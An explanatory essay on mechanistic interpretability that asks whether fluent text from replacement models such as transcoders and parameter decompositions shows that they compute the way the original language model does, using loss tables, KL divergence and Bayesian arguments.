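# Whether a replacement model's fluent text is evidence of faithfulness when its tokens differ from the original's

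## Replacement models and two meanings of faithfulness

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which researchers have swapped some internal parts for approximations that people can read more easily. Replacement models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what a trained network computes between its input and its output. Their parts often have recognisable meanings, such as "European surnames" or "names of sports", while the original model's internals are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers study the replacement to draw conclusions about the original, and those conclusions are only as good as the match between the two models. The easiest thing to inspect about a replacement model is the text it writes.

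A replacement model's text can read well and still differ from the original's. Suppose both models receive the prompt "The lighthouse keeper climbed the stairs and". The original continues with "lit the lamp before the fog came in", and the replacement continues with "found the window open and the floor wet with rain". Both continuations are good English and suit the prompt, but they have hardly a word in common. Readers need to know something about how a language model arrives at a word, and what the researchers changed, before they can tell whether the replacement works much as the original does. The different words don't settle the question, and neither does the fluency, though a badly broken copy would presumably produce gibberish.

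### How a language model arrives at a word

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Given a stretch of text, a model computes a score $s_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

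$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The top token is the one with the highest probability. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer research model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The top token was "basketball", with a probability of 65%.

To produce a passage, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, "basketball" would come up about two times in three, and the same model can produce two different stories from the same prompt.

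Inside the model, each position in the text has its own list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a list that stands for the token at that position, and each layer of the model adds to it in two stages. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the stages roughly as follows, for layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

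$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} = x^{\ell,t} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}\left(x^{\ell,1},\dots,x^{\ell,t}\right)$$

$$x^{\ell+1,t} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t}\right)$$

Attention, in the first line, brings in information from earlier positions. In the basketball example, it can carry information about "Jordan" forward to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), in the second line, transforms each position separately, using only that position's contents. Both stages add their output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier stages. A last matrix converts the final stream into the token scores. Normalisation steps between stages rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range.

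MLPs are a large part of what makes a model hard to read. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position. Each MLP expands them into 3,072 intermediate values, called neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron is active on a mixture of unrelated concepts, so they are less natural units of study than they appear. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept across many of them. Following one concept through several layers then requires tracking an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

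### Building the replacement

Dunefsky and colleagues took up an idea that other researchers had suggested but not explored, which is to put a different network in the MLP's place. Their transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and learns to predict the same output, but it is much wider and only a few of its units are active at a time. With $x$ as the MLP's input, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

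where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when that feature becomes active, and a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it then adds to the output. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second term grows with the features' total activation, so training pushes most activations to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

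Sparsity makes the features readable, or at least more readable than neurons. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, connects most strongly to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 50 random features from a transcoder on a 410-million-parameter model, mixed with features from a rival method without knowing which were which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the 50 transcoder features and a possible one in another eight. They made these judgements by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, and a label that fits those texts may miss what the feature does elsewhere.

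A transcoder of this kind serves one layer and its features write only to that layer, hence the name per-layer transcoder (PLT). Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its features at layer $\ell$ have the activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right)$$

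JumpReLU lets a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum of contributions from that layer's features and those of all earlier layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ maps the features at layer $\ell'$ to their contribution to the estimate for layer $\ell$. The estimate for layer 3, for example, is the sum of three decoder outputs, one each from the features at layers 1, 2 and 3.

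A CLT has extra decoders because concepts persist across layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a feature that becomes active at one layer and keeps influencing later ones. Per-layer transcoders would tend to learn a separate version of it at every layer, while a CLT can represent it once, which shortens the explanations. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

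The training loss again has two parts. With $y^{\ell}$ as the true MLP output, the parts are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ gathers everything that feature $i$ writes to any layer, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises at first and then levels off. A feature that is already strongly active therefore costs little more if it grows stronger, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Later work varies how the active features are shared out: *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates a fixed budget, 360 per token in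 one comparison, across the layers as the input requires.

Nothing in either loss refers to the next token. The transcoder learns to reproduce MLP outputs, and only afterwards do researchers install it in the model. The replacement model then runs as follows:

1. The original's embeddings turn the prompt into a residual stream.
2. At each layer, the original's attention weights do their usual work on whatever the stream contains.
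3. Where the stream enters the MLP, the CLT computes the features for that layer.
4. The estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ goes into the stream in place of the MLP's output.
5. After the last layer, the original's final matrix produces the token scores.

The replacement model keeps the original's embeddings, attention weights, normalisation and final matrix, but its activations differ. The CLT was trained on inputs from the original model, whereas in the replacement model its inputs contain its own earlier errors. An error at layer 3 changes the inputs to attention and to the features at layer 4, and the errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt closely, they use a local replacement model, which adds the errors back so that its outputs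 match the original's exactly.

A second family of methods splits up the original model's own weights instead of training a substitute for the MLP. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$, plus a small remainder. Goodfire, the company behind the method, explains the intuition in its *Paper Summary* that the weights may store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and that one should be able to remove this fact without harm on prompts that don't use it. A separate network estimates a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each piece at each position in the text. Researchers then multiply the piece by a mask, which can be any number between $g$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 must therefore stay, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The team split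 the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used at all and an average of 205 had some importance at a given position. The masked model is also a replacement model and can also write text. Unlike the CLT version, it covers attention as well as the MLPs.

### What "faithful" can mean

Three properties of a replacement model are easy to confuse. One is fluency, which is how grammatical and coherent its text is. A reader can judge fluency without seeing the original model's text. For example, the lighthouse continuation about the wet floor is fluent regardless of what the original model wrote.

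Output agreement is how closely the replacement's predictions match the original's on the same input. A simple measure is top-token agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. A finer one is the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the replacement gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

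It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the replacement assigns less probability to tokens that the original favours.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement computes its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues estimate it with perturbation tests, in which they make the same internal change in both models and compare the effects.

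The literature uses the word "faithful" for both of the last two properties. Dunefsky and colleagues call the reconstruction term in their loss function the "faithfulness loss". *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1, reports "end-to-end faithfulness" after replacing 32 MLPs at once and comparing the finished pictures on 512 prompts. The pictures were qualitatively the same, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, which traces the internal parts that produce a result. That conclusion requires the second kind of faithfulness, but comparing pictures tests the first.

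*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to this step because matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, which supports only conclusions that behaviour can settle. Under this criterion, two mechanisms that give the same output in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also requires more than matching outputs. A replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own, and perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original.

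Part of the confusion comes from the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder, the standard tool before transcoders, breaks a model's activations into readable features and then rebuilds the same activations. It describes what a layer contains, not how the model computed it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the same Anthropic team, Olah (2025) observes that any readable set of features that accounts for the activations is a valid description of them. A transcoder, however, stands in for a computation, and it can have readable features and low error while getting from input to output by a different route than the original. Olah writes that he underappreciated at the time how radical this change was.

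### Two ways to sort a list

Olah's comparison is with sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different procedures. Take the list 3, 4, 1, 2. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, which gives 1, 4, 3, 2. It then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Its first swap gives 3, 1, 4, 2, and it needs three more to finish. Someone who saw only the finished lists could not tell the two programs apart, even after a million tests, but a description of bubble sort would still be wrong about a program that runs selection sort.

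Poor reconstruction is stronger evidence against faithfulness than good reconstruction is for it. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. If the parts a method has identified cannot reproduce the model's behaviour, the method has missed something important or included something spurious.

Olah himself replies to the sorting comparison by pointing out that transcoders have to match more than the final answer, since training compares them with the original at every layer. If two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. In the example above, the first swap would reveal the difference. This requirement limits how much a transcoder can differ from the original, but a transcoder can still produce the right output for a layer by the wrong means within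 that layer. Olah constructs a small case in which one does.

With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) the constraint is looser still, because the estimate for layer 9 may come largely from features at layer 1. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT folded the Copenhagen chain into features at layer 1 and no longer showed this exchange. If the original model does work through that exchange, the CLT's account is wrong on this point even where its estimates are accurate. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the design that shortens the explanation also makes this kind of error more likely.

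### Why the difference matters

A replacement model used only to predict what the original will write needs to match the original's outputs on the kinds of input it will receive, but it doesn't need to match the original's mechanism.

People who rely on an explanation usually want to apply it beyond the inputs already tested. Confusing selection sort with bubble sort would never lead to a wrong forecast of the output, because both are correct on every list. A program that has memorised the answers for every list in the test set is more worrying, because it agrees with a real sorting program on all of those lists but fails on the first new one. Ameisen and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own method. They write that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original's and go badly wrong on other kinds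 of input. They hope that broad training data and the layer-by-layer comparison reduce this risk, but say they cannot guarantee it.

Suppose a safety team wants to know why a model refuses requests for help with malware. In the replacement model, the refusal depends on a feature that is active on harmful requests in general, so the team expects the original to refuse such requests in unusual wording too. But suppose the original's refusal actually depends on a handful of tell-tale words. The two mechanisms give the same result on ordinary requests, so comparing outputs on those requests doesn't reveal the difference. It shows up only when a request avoids those words. The team wanted the explanation for requests like that, because for ordinary ones it could have just run the original model.

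The same applies to anyone who wants to edit a model. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the network it imitates, which makes it hard to translate an explanation into a precise edit of the original's weights. With their own method, they found a piece of the weights that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and rewrote it so that the model completes emoticons as shocked faces. Such an edit depends on that piece doing what the explanation says it does in the original model. If the explanation were wrong, the editor would change the wrong weights, even if the replacement model's text was fluent.

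## What fluent text can show

Bushnaq and colleagues made their emoticon edit in a small language model they had trained, and they published passages of its text next to passages from the decomposed versions. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, takes in at most 512 tokens at once, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. A model this small presumably produces rather loose prose, so a replacement's text doesn't have to be good to match it.

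The researchers can make several replacement models from the decomposition by multiplying its pieces by different masks. The mildest masks keep every piece in full. Stricter masks keep only the pieces whose estimated importance exceeds a threshold. The researchers can also draw each mask at random from its permitted range. In the harshest test, an optimiser searches that range step by step for the masks that damage the output most.

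Bushnaq and colleagues judge most of the generated texts to be similar to the original model's. They were surprised that the text still made some sense after 20 steps of the adversarial search. Their explanation is that the search can alter only pieces that the method has rated unimportant. Longer searches push the predictions much further from the original's.

These similarity judgements were made by eye, and two continuations of a legal notice may seem similar only because both read like legal notices. The comparison is still some evidence in the decomposition's favour, since a method that had discarded the weights needed for grammar would have produced visibly worse text. The adversarial result, however, counts against using text as a test, because the output still made some sense even though the researchers had set out to ruin it.

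### What the loss adds to the text

The usual score for a language model's predictions is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The original scores 2.71 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.71}$, or 6.7%, for the correct token. Bushnaq and colleagues report these figures for the decomposed versions, all without the small remainder that the pieces don't cover:

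| Version | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

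The versions look close in loss but further apart when the difference is measured in training compute. In the worst version, the typical probability of the correct token is 4.9% instead of 6.7%. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original had used when its loss was as high as the replacement's is now. The version in the bottom row has a loss of 3.02, which the original had reached after 8% of its training. That version therefore predicts text no better than an early checkpoint, a copy of the original saved at that point.

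The two columns differ so much because training brings large gains at first and small ones later. A model that guessed at random among the 50,277 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The first 8% of the compute lowered the original's loss from near that value to 3.02, and the other 92% lowered it by only 0.31. The last 0.01 of that reduction took more than a sixth of the compute. Much of what separates the finished model from a partly trained one therefore changes the loss by so little that a reader would probably struggle to notice the difference in a paragraph of text.

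Many small errors, spread over everything the model does, could produce the same loss, so the replacement doesn't necessarily lack exactly what the original learned late in training. The 8% figure may not be a poor result, either. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find was 10%, from a study that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. They caution that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally well.

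The version that keeps every piece in full has the best score but is the least useful as an explanation. Its pieces add up to almost exactly the original weights, so its text is bound to resemble the original's, and this doesn't show which pieces matter. The interesting claim is that about 205 pieces per position are enough. The versions that remove the rest test this claim, and they recover between 8% and 12% of the compute. Anyone shown a fluent sample from a decomposed model therefore needs to know which masks produced it.

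Cross-entropy also compares the replacement with the test documents, not with the original model. Suppose the next word in a document is "lamp" and two models each give it a probability of 20%, but one gives "fire" 50% and the other gives "door" 50%. Both have a loss of 1.61 on this word, but they would tend to write different sentences. Equal loss therefore doesn't guarantee that two models write the same words, and it is even weaker evidence that they work in the same way.

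Bushnaq and colleagues consider reproducing the original's behaviour necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, four properties together justify confidence in the pieces: they behave like the original model, add up to its weights, are simple, and are needed as rarely as possible.

### Judging a replacement by pictures and labels

*DifFRACT* inferred that its transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis because the pictures generated with them were similar to the original model's. This is a stricter test than asking whether a picture looks good. But the image generator has 57 blocks, and the transcoders replace MLPs in only the first 16. The other 41 blocks run unchanged, as does the attention in all 57. Most of the computation behind each picture is therefore still the original model's, and it may mask errors that the transcoders introduce.

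A good picture can also accompany an incomplete explanation. *DifFRACT* explains a feature with an attribution graph, a diagram of which earlier features made it active. For features that describe the image, the readable features in the simplified graphs account for 46% of the value being explained. Another 30% comes from the transcoders' errors and from branches the search didn't explore. For features that describe the text prompt, readable features account for 84%.

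The paper's stronger evidence comes from its interventions, in which the researchers change a feature during generation and observe the result. The model makes a picture in four steps. In the graphs, the text prompt's share of influence falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. If this is right, suppressing the text features for "cat" should remove the cat early on but not later. The researchers tried both on 12 prompts with three random seeds each, and annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Suppression in the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2% of the pictures, and suppression in the last two never did. Earlier work had already found that text matters mostly at the start, so the experiment mainly tested the graphs, and it could have shown them to be wrong.

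In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) judge their replacements by classification accuracy. A vision transformer works much like a language model, except that most of its tokens are patches of an image. The CLIP models in this study also have a summary token that collects information about the whole image. CLIP compares this token's final contents with representations of the possible class names and picks the closest. The researchers replaced MLPs with a CLT and counted how many images still received the correct label. They argue that a CLT accurate enough to take the MLPs' place can serve as a "reliable proxy" for the original.

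Accuracy depends on how much of the original model the CLT replaces. On ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 classes, one of the original models labels 80.42% correctly. Accuracy is 80.86% with the CLT in all 12 layers but only at the summary token, and 80.44% with the CLT at every token but only in the last five layers. With the CLT at every token in every layer, it falls to 68.90%. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore limit their claim of accurate replacement mainly to the later layers and the summary token. Both cases keep a large part of the original model, since the image patches still pass through the original MLPs at every layer in the summary-token case, and the first seven layers remain intact in the later-layer case.

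In some tests the replacement did better than the original. On CIFAR-100, another set of images, replacing the last five layers raised accuracy from 61.65% to 62.08%. The gain is useful in a classifier, but it counts slightly against the replacement as a copy, because the two models must have labelled some images differently. Accuracy is also a loose measure of agreement. Two models that are each right on 62% of images could disagree on as many as 76% if they never got the same image wrong.

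In this study, accuracy also gives no reason to prefer one replacement model's description of the mechanism to another's. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders, whose accuracy was almost the same as the CLT's, at 80.46% with replacement at the summary token only and 70.10% with everything replaced. But the CLT attributes the last MLP's output to many earlier layers, at least for the summary token, and the researchers present this as an insight into the original model that per-layer methods cannot provide.

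The researchers test the CLT's description separately. They replace only the last layer's MLP output with the CLT's estimate, then delete parts of that estimate. Deleting the highest-ranked source layer's contribution lowers ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four contributions gives 80.56%. These results show which contributions matter within the CLT's estimate. They don't establish that the original combines information from earlier layers as the CLT does, because the original's last MLP reads only the stream at its own layer.

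### How much fluency should change anyone's mind

Whether fluency is evidence of faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful replacements are fluent too. Suppose that 95% of faithful replacements write fluent text and that 90% of unfaithful ones do. These numbers are invented, and they treat faithfulness as all or nothing when it is really a matter of degree. Suppose also that a researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that a new replacement is faithful or unfaithful. After she reads a fluent passage, Bayes' rule gives

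$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

Her confidence has gone from 50% to 51%. If the text had been garbled, the calculation would have been

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{garbled}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

Garbled text is therefore much more informative than fluent text, but on these numbers it appears only 7.5% of the time. Generating a few passages is an easy way to catch a badly broken replacement, but the researcher will usually learn almost nothing from it.

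Reading more passages after the first few doesn't help much either, because they all come from the same replacement. A replacement that has written a fluent passage about lighthouses will most likely write a fluent one about tax law, whether or not it is faithful. Twenty fluent passages therefore leave her confidence below the roughly 75% it would reach if each were independent evidence.

Garbled text may come from a missed or spurious mechanism, or from small errors that build up across parts that are individually reasonable. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy under full replacement to this kind of accumulated error, particularly from the early layers. A transcoder that produces garbled text under full replacement could still be useful for explaining a single later layer.

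The result depends most on the invented figure of 90% for the share of unfaithful replacements that write fluent text. If the share were only 20%, one fluent passage would raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 83%. There are good reasons to think the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 20%.

### Why unfaithful replacements are usually fluent

A replacement model can write fluently partly because it still contains much of the original. With transcoders, attention keeps its original weights and can still carry information about a sentence's subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. If an MLP's substitute gets its contribution somewhat wrong, the error is only one part of the later layers' input. Parameter decomposition splits up the attention weights too, but Bushnaq and colleagues left the embedding and final matrices whole. In their model, these matrices share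 the same weights, which account for about 39 million of the 67 million parameters.

Training also pushes the substitutes towards fluent text, whether or not they compute it the way the original does. A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the original's MLPs, so the later layers receive inputs much like those they received in the original. Those layers can then function as usual even if the transcoder reached its output by the wrong steps. Parameter decomposition encourages fluent text more directly, because its training penalises differences between the masked model's predictions and the original's. A fluent sample from such a model mainly confirms that the training worked.

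The training target also affects comparisons between methods. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, their decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. They note that this comparison was arguably unfair, because they had trained the decomposition to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, the clear advantage disappeared. A replacement can therefore produce better text than another because it was trained for better output, without capturing more of the original's mechanisms.

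Bushnaq and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a transcoder has a separate feature for every example in its training data. It would memorise the data without finding any of the general patterns that the original model uses. Its estimates could still be excellent, and the replacement model would write fluent text, at least on prompts resembling that data. Real transcoders show a milder version of this problem. When the team enlarged its transcoders from about 4,000 features to about 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. On inspection, the larger transcoders had mostly split broad features into narrower ones. In the parameter decomposition, by contrast, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many were available.

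Finally, researchers presumably discard replacements that produce gibberish, or adjust them until they improve, so the replacements that appear in papers have already been selected for fluency. The share of unfaithful replacements that write fluent text is therefore likely to be even higher in papers than among all trained replacements.

### Baselines that would make fluency informative

Comparison models would replace the invented 90% with a measurement. The simplest is the original model with its MLP outputs set to zero. If it still writes passable sentences, then attention and the embeddings are enough to produce them, and such sentences from the replacement model can't be attributed to its transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues include this baseline in their chart of loss, where it shows how bad the predictions become without MLPs. Text generated by the same model would show how much fluency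 remains without them.

An early checkpoint of the original is a harder comparison. For the replacement with a loss of 3.02, the matching checkpoint is the original after 8% of its training. If readers can't tell the checkpoint's text from the replacement's, the replacement's fluency is what one would expect from any model with that loss. But the checkpoint shares a history with the finished model and may already contain some of the same mechanisms, so similar text from the checkpoint and the replacement could reflect real internal similarities.

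A third baseline, an unrelated model with the same loss, avoids this difficulty. It is trained on the same documents, but from a different random start or with a different architecture. It has none of the original's weights and is not trained to imitate the original's activations. It might still learn some of the same mechanisms from the shared text, but nobody would offer it as an account of how the original works. If it writes as fluently as the replacement, then the replacement's fluency does not make it a better guide to the original.

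All of these comparisons need a fair way of judging the text. The evaluations in *DifFRACT* are a reasonable example to follow. Annotators answered one fixed question about each pair of pictures, chose from preset answers, and didn't know which intervention they were looking at. In five of the ten experiments, three people judged every pair and agreed well. A study of text could do the same with passages from the original, the replacement and the three baselines, all generated with the same prompts and sampling settings.

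If a replacement model clearly beat all three baselines, neither leftover parts of the original nor ordinary skill at prediction would be enough to explain its fluency. This result still wouldn't show that the replacement works like the original, because the transcoder that had memorised its training data could also beat all three on prompts that resembled that data.

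## How to read a token that differs

When two continuations differ from the first word, the models may have made nearly the same prediction or very different ones. After the prompt about the lighthouse keeper, the original wrote "lit" and the replacement wrote "found". If the original gave "lit" a probability of 41% and "found" 39%, a tiny change was enough to put "found" ahead. If it gave "lit" 90%, the replacement has lost something important. The text alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers compare the probabilities.

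### Scoring two predictions

Let $p^{(t)}$ be the original's next-token distribution at position $t$ and $q^{(t)}$ the replacement's. Over $T$ positions, top-token agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_i p_i^{(t)} = \arg\max_i q_i^{(t)}\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 where both models rank the same token first and 0 elsewhere. Some papers report $1-A$ as the top-1 error. The score is easy to understand, but it ignores how far ahead the top token was and how the probabilities of the other tokens changed.

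The KL divergence takes these into account. Researchers average it over the same positions, and its unit is the nat when they use natural logarithms. An average of 0.05 nats could mean a small difference at every position, or perfect agreement at 99 positions out of 100 and a difference of 5 nats at the other one. The result depends on which model comes first in the formula, usually the original.

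The cross-entropy loss uses only the probability of the token that came next. If the original model generated the text by sampling, the replacement's loss exceeds the original's by exactly the KL divergence, on average. If people wrote the text, the difference can be smaller than the KL divergence, or even zero or negative, because neither model predicts human writing perfectly.

### Near ties and overturned favourites

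Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "lit", "found" and "saw", with probabilities in that order. The table compares three ways a replacement's prediction could differ from the original's.

| Case | Original | Replacement | Same top token? | KL divergence (nats) | Two samples from the original differ | One sample from each model differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.41, 0.39, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.20 | No | 0.001 | 64% | 64% |
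| Overturned favourite | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | No | 0.51 | 18.5% | 57% |
| Weakened favourite | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Yes | 0.55 | 18.5% | 61% |

In the near tie, the top token changes although the two predictions are almost the same. The contributions of "lit" and "found" to the divergence nearly cancel:

$$0.41\ln\frac{0.41}{0.39} + 0.39\ln\frac{0.39}{0.41} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.20} \approx 0.001$$

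The overturned favourite also counts as one disagreement, but its divergence is about 500 times as large:

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.45} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.51$$

With the weakened favourite, top-token agreement records a perfect match. Yet the replacement has gone from near certainty to something close to a guess, and the divergence is the largest of the three:

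$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.40} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.55$$

Cross-entropy can fail to show that the replacement's most likely token differs from the original's. If people write "lit" in 73% of such contexts, "found" in 22% and "saw" in 5%, both models have an average loss of about 0.89, because the original's overconfidence and the replacement's underconfidence raise the loss by about the same amount.

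A short calculation shows how much a changed top token reveals. Let $p_1$ be the original's probability for its top token and $p_2$ its probability for the runner-up. The smallest change that can cost the top token its lead makes the two equal, each with a probability of $(p_1+p_2)/2$, and leaves the rest alone. The divergence is then

$$D_{\min} = p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

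This comes to 0.00025 nats for the near tie and 0.46 nats for a favourite with 90% against 5%, so overturning the strong favourite takes a divergence at least 1,800 times as large. A disagreement is real evidence that the replacement computes something differently if the original was confident, but very little evidence if the original was near a tie.

The last two columns of the table show why differences in sampled text can mislead. Two draws from the original's near-tie distribution differ 64% of the time, since they match with a probability of only $0.41^2 + 0.39^2 + 0.20^2 \approx 0.36$. A draw from the original and a draw from the replacement also differ 64% of the time. Two samples that begin with different words are therefore compatible with identical models, so someone comparing sampled stories has to know how much the original's stories differ from one another.

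### Why both models need the same prefix

Researchers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Comparing the finished texts position by position is still unreliable after the first difference, because the models are then continuing different sentences. If the original writes "lit the lamp" and the replacement writes "quickly lit the lamp", both describe the same action, but no words match by position. The models might also both write "the" after different verbs, and that match would not show that they agree.

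The solution is to give both models the same text and compare their predictions at every position. Both then move on to the next token of that text, whatever they predicted, so each comparison is separate and uses identical input.

The choice of text affects the score. A passage sampled from the original model consists mostly of tokens to which that model gave high probability, so it probably contains fewer near ties than a passage written by a person. When the replacement writes freely, an odd word at the start becomes part of its input. This doesn't happen when both models are scored on a shared text, so the scores don't measure how well the replacement recovers.

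High agreement per token is compatible with frequent differences between whole passages. If a replacement agrees on 98.7% of tokens and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 greedy tokens all match is

$$0.987^{50} \approx 0.52$$

A replacement that agrees with the original on 98.7% of tokens would write a different 50-token passage about half the time if its errors were spread evenly. In practice errors probably cluster in difficult passages, so more passages have none. If half of all passages had no errors and the other half had an agreement rate of 97.4%, the average would still be 98.7%, but 63% of passages would match in full.

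### Half of the hard tokens

The best-known match rate for a full replacement is 50%, which Ameisen and colleagues reported in March 2025 for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model. They chose target tokens at random from short sequences in the Pile, excluding its books, and kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens. In one example, a patent text describes an optical fiber that "is optically", and the next token is "coupled". In another, a line of film dialogue ends with "Good", and the next token is "luck".

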